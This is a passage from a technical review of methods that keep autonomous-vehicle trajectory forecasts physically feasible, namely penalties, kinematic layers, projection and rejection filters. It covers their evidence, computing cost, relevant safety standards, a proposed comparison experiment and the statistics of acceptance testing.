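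In the braking example, the limit rises to 10.5 m/s² only after the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s². By then, the ego vehicle has already chosen a gap that is 5 meters too short. Koschi and Althoff propose switching to a mode that reduces the severity of a collision once it is inevitable. Set-based prediction therefore needs wide limits as much as a kinematic layer does, but it makes better use of them because it considers the extremes in every planning cycle.

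Althoff and Magdici tested their assumptions on recordings of 1,074 vehicles on a Los Angeles highway. With an acceleration limit of 10 m/s², no vehicle left its predicted region within 2 seconds. The true share of vehicles that would leave could still be as high as about 0.3%, and recordings from one morning on one highway may not include any skids or crashes.

### When prediction makes a vehicle too cautious

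The disc's area grows with the fourth power of time, so it is 81 times as large after 3 seconds as after 1. A planner that had to avoid the whole disc would soon have no path left. Althoff and Magdici therefore check only the next short stretch of the plan and its fail-safe maneuver.

Hidden road users make the problem worse. *Don't double it* (2026) describes early systems that assumed an infinitely long vehicle could emerge from any blind spot at maximum speed. This assumption can cause deadlocks in dense traffic. It can even be dangerous, because other drivers find the autonomous vehicle hard to predict.

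Assuming that others obey traffic rules reduces the space a planner has to keep free, but someone may break a rule. Leaving a rule out of the prediction, however, can leave the planner without a safe path. In the Munich drives, the software usually found a safe path, even in crowded traffic. In one of the few failures, the map data did not include the right of way at a junction, so the prediction allowed an oncoming car to cross the ego vehicle's lane. Koschi and Althoff ran the prediction live but calculated the paths afterward, because they did not yet have official approval to let the planner drive. The drives therefore show that safe paths existed, but not how the car would have behaved in traffic.

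Covering even slightly more possibilities makes an acceptable plan harder to find. Hu and colleagues normally check a plan against only the most probable forecast for each road user. When they required clearance from every forecast with a probability of at least 10%, the share of cases without an acceptable plan rose from 11.2% to 22.6%.

### Effects on the ego vehicle's driving

Few studies measure whether feasible predictions lead to better driving. Most of the evidence concerns prediction accuracy, which is an unreliable guide to driving performance. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared ten predictors using two planners in a simulator and found no strong correlation between errors on recorded data and driving performance. One reason is that the forecasts change how the ego vehicle drives, which changes how other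 road users respond. Another is that a slow predictor leaves the planner less time.

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate forecasts do not always improve driving. In some cases, networks with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well as the full versions or better. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) reports the same mismatch and proposes a score that also rewards diverse forecasts in critical situations. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) offers a partial explanation, which is that earlier studies compared different kinds of models, whereas its own closed-loop tests compare different sizes of one model.

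Bouzidi and colleagues name consistency between successive forecasts as another factor, and a motion model can improve or worsen it. In the roundabout simulation by Chang and colleagues, the score for disagreement between successive forecasts was 37.5 for predicted positions, 11.5 with a bicycle layer and 74.0 with acceleration along two axes. The car in that simulation followed its own forecasts, so the collision rates do not measure how a planner responds to feasible forecasts of other road users.

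The clearest results concern the ego vehicle's own plans. Zhang and colleagues smooth the planned path between the car's recent positions and the planned endpoint, keeping both fixed. Their method does not enforce limits directly, but for the planner VaVAM it reduced the share of points that broke a limit from 44% to zero on part of the test set. The table shows results from the HUGSIM simulator, where higher scores are better.

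| Planner | Driving score | No-collision score | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaVAM | 18.1 → 31.0 | 52 → 54 | 14 → 97 |
| UniAD | 26.8 → 32.4 | 69 → 72 | 72 → 100 |
| LTF | 17.9 → 20.7 | 44 → 38 | 100 → 100 |
| VAD | 15.7 → 17.4 | 55 → 52 | 100 → 100 |
| DrivoR | 34.6 → 36.2 | 63 → 62 | 97 → 96 |

The driving score improved for every planner, but the no-collision score fell for three of the five. The two planners with clear comfort problems improved the most. In a second simulator, at-fault collisions fell in all three setups, for example from 9.3% to 5.5% for DiffusionDrive. Zhang and colleagues note that their method ignores other road users and may need a separate safety layer.

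They also replaced the smoothing with an optimizer that enforces a bicycle model. On the same part of the test set, VaVAM scored 34.8 with this optimizer, 39.6 with smoothing and 23.1 with neither. Enforcing a motion model therefore helped make these plans easier to follow, but less than smoothing did.

Hu and colleagues adjust VAD's plans with a motion model to keep them within the vehicle's limits, discard plans that come too close to a predicted vehicle, and add emergency braking. Over 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97. This drop reflects all three changes together, and SafetyNet's much larger reduction likewise combines the effects of its checks and fallback, so neither result isolates the effect of feasibility.

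None of these studies compares collisions with and without feasibility limits on the forecasts of other road users while keeping the planner and predictor the same. For now, the case that feasible forecasts of other road users make driving safer rests mainly on the argument that physically impossible forecasts mislead the planner.

### Standards and regulation

The main safety standards for automated vehicles address the risk from the whole system, and feasible predictions are only a small part of that system. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because a function is poorly specified or performs inadequately. The braking example is one such hazard, since the predictor does what its developer specified. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including their training data and their monitoring after release.

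UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It does not prescribe a particular technology. A developer could cite a kinematic layer as evidence, but would also have to justify the layer's limits and explain what happens when real traffic exceeds them.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes at up to its full capability, unless another vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap. In the example, a planner that assumed a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s² would fail this requirement.

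In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned component may operate and to monitor whether its inputs stay within them. A feasibility filter checks only the output, so it would not detect unfamiliar inputs that lead to a wrong but feasible forecast.

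## Choosing a method and testing it

The four methods require different access to the predictor, which often rules out some of them before accuracy becomes an issue.

| Method | What it guarantees | Access needed | Retraining | Computation in use | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Nothing | Training loss | Yes | None | Violations on inputs unlike the training data |
| Kinematic layer | Its motion model and control limits | Output layer and training | Yes | Usually under 1 ms per vehicle | An error in the starting state affects the whole forecast |
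| Projection or correction | The stated limits if the solver finishes, otherwise at most the motion model | Finished trajectories | No | 2.5 to 5 ms per trajectory for MaDE | A feasible forecast far from the driver's real path |
| Rejection with fallback | The tested limits, for accepted trajectories only | Finished trajectories | No | Simple arithmetic, plus new draws or the fallback | Loss of the one mode that was right |

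A corrector may still need its own training. Yu and colleagues spent about an hour training each copy of MaDE, compared with about five minutes for each of the small predictors it corrects.

### Four questions, in order

1. Is it possible to retrain the predictor? If a supplier delivers it as finished software, only correction and rejection remain.
2. Is the motion model known? If so, a kinematic layer suits a predictor that the developer can retrain, and projection suits one that is fixed. If not, a penalty or a rejection filter can work with limits on speed and acceleration alone.
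3. Is there a usable fallback? Without one, a rejection filter can only raise an alarm.
4. How much time does each cycle leave? Penalties, kinematic layers and limit checks take little or none, but an iterative correction may not fit.

The second question is hard to answer. *G2LTraj* (2024) tried a Kalman filter as a correction step for infeasible forecasts, and it did not improve on the paper's own method. The paper explains that the filter needs a precise motion model for each road user, and it is difficult to know whether someone will go straight or turn. A bicycle model avoids part of this problem because it leaves the steering angle open, but it still has to fit the vehicle. For a semitrailer or a car on a tow rope, the answer to the second question is usually no.

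The answer to the third question depends on whose trajectory it is. The ego vehicle can fall back on a rule-based plan or a controlled stop. For another driver, the usual fallback is a constant-velocity forecast, which is often less accurate.

### Methods that work together

A kinematic layer and a friction check work well together. Most layers allow turns that are too fast for the tires, and the check catches these. The check can also take acceleration, speed and curvature directly from the layer instead of computing them from positions.

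A check on centripetal acceleration would flag about 9% of the trajectories from PTNet, the predictor that steers along lane routes. The system could keep the path of each flagged trajectory and reduce the speed instead of discarding it. The corrected prediction would have the car arriving later than the network predicted, but it would still include the possible turn, so the planner could account for it.

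Penalties also help projections, which work best when the raw prediction is nearly feasible. *DiffSlack* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026) trains a network to plan paths around obstacles, using only penalties for the first 300 passes through the data and then switching on a projection layer for another 100. Starting with the projection would be unstable because its solver converges only from points close to the feasible set.

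Projection needs a fallback for when the solver finds no solution. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) suggests switching to a fail-safe controller or continuing with the previous solution.

Projecting a kinematic layer's output onto a set of limits changes nothing if the layer already enforces those limits. Smoothing a corrected trajectory can make it violate the limits again, because a smoother doesn't enforce them. The limit check should therefore be the last step before the planner.

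### Three hundred trajectories in a tenth of a second

Suppose a car tracks 50 road users and predicts six modes for each, making 300 trajectories per 100-millisecond cycle. The table uses the average times that Yu and colleagues measured in batches of 16.

| Correction | Trajectories | Time per trajectory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaDE, all modes | 300 | 2.5 ms | 750 ms |
| MaDE, most probable mode only | 50 | 2.5 ms | 125 ms |
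| Kalman smoother, all modes | 300 | 0.27 ms | 82 ms |
| Clamping, all modes | 300 | 0.0004 ms | 0.1 ms |

Only the smoother and clamping fit the time limit, and neither ensures feasibility. MaDE's average includes some very slow batches, but even at the fastest measured rate of 0.61 milliseconds per trajectory, 300 corrections would take 184 milliseconds. The slowest batch of 16 took 258 milliseconds.

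These times come from unoptimized, double-precision research code, so a production version could be faster. But each forecast had only 15 steps. A 6-second forecast at ten steps per second has 60, so it would take about four times as long.

A graphics processor handles many trajectories in parallel, so a batch of 16 typically took only about four times as long as a single trajectory. But each time step lasts until the slowest correction in the batch ends, and about 1% of MaDE's corrections use all 50 permitted iterations without success. If these failures were independent, 95% of the steps in a batch of 300 would include at least one. Each such step seems to add 6 or 7 milliseconds, so a 15-step forecast would need more than 90 milliseconds even if the extra trajectories added no other computing time. Larger batches therefore help only if the cap on iterations is lowered, which leaves more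 corrections unfinished.

The better remedy is to correct fewer trajectories. If prediction and planning use 80 of the 100 milliseconds, the remaining 20 are enough for eight corrections at the average speed. The system can first check all 300 trajectories, which takes only simple arithmetic, and then correct those that fail. This works if no more than about 3% fail. A developer can get closer to that rate by training the predictor with a penalty or a kinematic layer. The system can also skip vehicles that cannot reach the ego vehicle's path within the horizon. The developer also needs to define what happens to failed trajectories that are still uncorrected at the deadline. For example, the system could flag them so that the planner keeps extra distance.

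The ego vehicle has only one plan to correct, so slower methods become practical. DiffSlack takes 98 milliseconds per path on an older desktop graphics card. That would fill the whole cycle, but a planner that updates twice a second could use it.

### Comparisons on the same task

No published study appears to compare a penalty, a kinematic layer and a rejection filter on the same predictor and dataset. Yu et al. compare clamping, smoothing and correction, but don't include a penalty or a kinematic layer. Baden et al. and Abouelazm et al. test kinematic layers but no rejection filter.

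The closest substitute comes from path planning, where Wang, Fang and Zhang compared a penalty with three projection or correction methods on 20,000 simulated scenes, each with eight obstacles. Each path has 40 points and must satisfy 200 constraints: 120 on collisions, 40 on curvature and 40 on the spacing between points. A path counts as a success if it has no collisions.

| Method | Success | Curvature score | Time per path |
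|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of an expert planner | 36.3% | 99.6% | 0.2 ms |
| Imitation with penalties | 72.7% | 98.6% | 0.2 ms |
| DC3, 50 correction steps | 82.8% | 97.1% | 101 ms |
| DC3, 100 correction steps | 86.4% | 97.2% | 203 ms |
| ENFORCE, another projection layer | 84.1% | 97.3% | 110 ms |
| DiffSlack | 93.8% | 99.5% | 98 ms |
| Conventional optimizer | 82.4% | 100% | 1,531 ms |

The penalty doubled the success rate without adding computing time, and projection raised it further but took about 500 times as long. The two imitation networks learned from expert paths, while the other three learned methods had only a rough guide to the route. A separate test varied the constraint method and the training signal independently, and projection produced more collision-free paths than the penalty under both signals.

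The curvature score is the average ratio of permitted to actual curvature, capped at 1, so it does not give the share of feasible paths. A path that exceeds the limit by 25% at one of its 40 points scores 99.5%. Any number of DiffSlack's paths, from none to all, could contain such a violation. DiffSlack's theory guarantees feasibility only if the solver converges, and the solver stops after at most 50 iterations.

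A controller in the CARLA simulator then followed 2,000 collision-free paths from each of four methods. The controller's typical sideways error was 8 centimeters for DiffSlack and 11 for DC3, ENFORCE and the penalty. Correcting a path therefore did not always make it easier to drive. Wang and colleagues suspect that DC3 and ENFORCE leave sharp local bends where they push a path away from an obstacle.

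### Evidence from robots and trial-and-error learning

*HardFlow* (Li, Alim and Azizan, 2025) compares filtering with correction more directly, although it concerns a robot's own actions. Li, Alim and Azizan used one generative model to plan the robot's movements around obstacles. Drawing 64 trajectories and keeping the best feasible one led to safe movements in 50% of trials, while optimizing a finished trajectory under the constraints did so in only 4%. The HardFlow method, which steers the trajectory while the model generates it, reached 100% but took about three times as long.

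The optimized trajectories satisfied every stated constraint, yet the robot could not reliably follow them. The optimizer minimized the distance to the target without penalizing departures from the model's original trajectory, so it produced motions that were infeasible in ways the constraints did not cover. HardFlow includes a term that penalizes large changes, and removing that term lowered HardFlow's safety rate to 10%. A projection should do better than the optimizer in this test because it minimizes the change by definition. The result still shows that satisfying an incomplete list of constraints does not ensure that the robot can follow the trajectory.

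In an older study of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways to keep the agent from taking unsafe actions: replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one, projecting it onto the nearest safe one, or letting the agent choose only from safe actions. They tested these methods mainly on stabilizing a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each.

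All three methods prevented every safety violation. Replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection without a solution, and Krasowski and colleagues advise against using projection unless a suitable formulation already exists. They also found that projecting onto the boundary of the safe set leaves few safe actions for the next step, and propose aiming slightly inside the boundary.

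The ranking should not carry over to forecasts, because a forecast has to match what another driver does. A random replacement may work well for an agent, which can choose any safe action that serves its goal, but a randomly chosen feasible trajectory would be useless as a forecast. The numerical problems with projection are more likely to transfer, because they come from the solver.

### The missing experiment

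*Exactness Matters for Physical Rule Enforcement* (2026) offers a template from fluid dynamics. It compares one forecaster without constraints, with a training penalty, with projection only during evaluation, and with projection throughout the forecast. Models trained with a projection use the same kind of projection and number of iterations in evaluation.

A version for traffic would need four kinds of network, identical except for the constraint:

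- an unconstrained network
- one with a linear hinge penalty
- one with a kinematic layer
- one with a projection during training

The unconstrained network's forecasts can also be used to test projection after prediction and rejection with a constant-velocity fallback. The kinematic network can be run with and without a friction check. With five training runs per network, the experiment takes 20 training runs plus the search for a penalty weight.

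The loss, the length of training, the limits and the numerical method should be the same throughout, unlike in Baden and colleagues' comparison with the published HPTR. The experiment should also use two datasets with different noise levels, such as Argoverse 2 and Waymo. If the kinematic layer raises the position error only on the noisier dataset, noise in the recordings is the likely cause. If it raises the error on both, training difficulties are the better explanation.

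Training with a projection needs particular care. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes treating the projection as part of the agent from treating it as part of the environment. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), boundary projection reduced performance because no gradient passes through it in the direction of the correction. Adding a term to the loss mostly improved the results. A fair experiment would include such a term, because projection could otherwise perform worse due to an easily fixed problem.

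Finally, the same planner should drive in simulation with each set of forecasts. Counting its collisions and unnecessary stops would show whether feasible forecasts of other road users make driving safer.

### An acceptance test

A developer does not have to wait for that experiment to test a particular system. A useful test has seven parts:

1. Fix the motion model, the limits, the unit of counting and the pass marks before looking at any predictions. Include at least one limit that the method does not enforce.
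2. Score the recordings with the same code. If they fail about as often as the predictions, the test is mostly measuring noise.
3. Report position error and violations together, for the same forecasts and over several training runs.
4. Report stopped vehicles separately, as *FeaXDrive* does for speeds below 2 m/s, and give each rare maneuver its own count.
5. Count interventions, including clipped controls, corrections, rejections and uses of the fallback.
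6. Repeat the test on shifted data, such as another city, another sensor or a map with errors.
7. Measure the longest computing time as well as the average, on the vehicle's own computer and in the most crowded scenes.

Counting interventions as well as violations is useful because a predictor whose output always needs correction can have the same final violation rate as one whose output never does. The first predictor's position error, however, depends largely on the corrector. Developers can also track the intervention count after release, when the logs may not show where each road user actually went. A sudden increase suggests that traffic or sensors have changed.

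Testing on shifted data matters because ordinary test sets often closely resemble the training data. Yu and colleagues assign each recording entirely to the training or the test set, so no vehicle appears in both. But all four intersections appear in both sets, and the networks receive the location as an input. The results therefore measure performance on new traffic at intersections that were also in the training data.

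### How many forecasts are enough

Suppose a method produces no violations in *n* independent test windows, each with one forecast. If its true violation rate is *p*, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence follows from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For the 6,681 windows in Yu and colleagues' test, *p* would be about 0.045%, although none of the methods in that test had zero violations. A car that forecasts one trajectory for each of 50 road users ten times a second makes 1.8 million forecasts an hour, and at 0.045%, about 800 of them would be infeasible. Lowering the bound to 0.001% would take about 300,000 independent windows without a violation.

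However, the windows are not independent. A new one starts every second and each forecast covers 3 seconds, so neighboring forecasts share two-thirds of their horizon. Several windows also come from the same vehicle, and all of them come from four recordings. The table shows how the bound changes with the unit that the developer treats as independent. Each bound applies to the share of those units with a violation.

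| Independent unit | Number | Upper bound after zero violations |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 6,681 | 0.045% |
| Forecast without overlap | About 2,230 | 0.13% |
| Vehicle | At most 1,265 | At least 0.24% |
| Recording | 4 | 53% |

Whether the right unit is the window, the vehicle or the recording depends on the likely cause of a violation. Random jitter differs between windows, a wrong wheelbase affects every forecast for a vehicle, and a badly calibrated camera can spoil a whole recording. More windows from the same four recordings would not help rule out a calibration error.

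Rare maneuvers have the same problem on a smaller scale. If one window in a thousand contains a U-turn, the test set includes about seven. Even if all seven pass, the violation rate for U-turns could be as high as 35%. A developer has to collect such cases deliberately, because enlarging a random sample adds very few of them.

This calculation is needed for penalties, for corrections that may stop early, and for any limit a kinematic layer leaves out. It isn't needed for the limits the layer enforces, because a single violation of those would indicate a software error.
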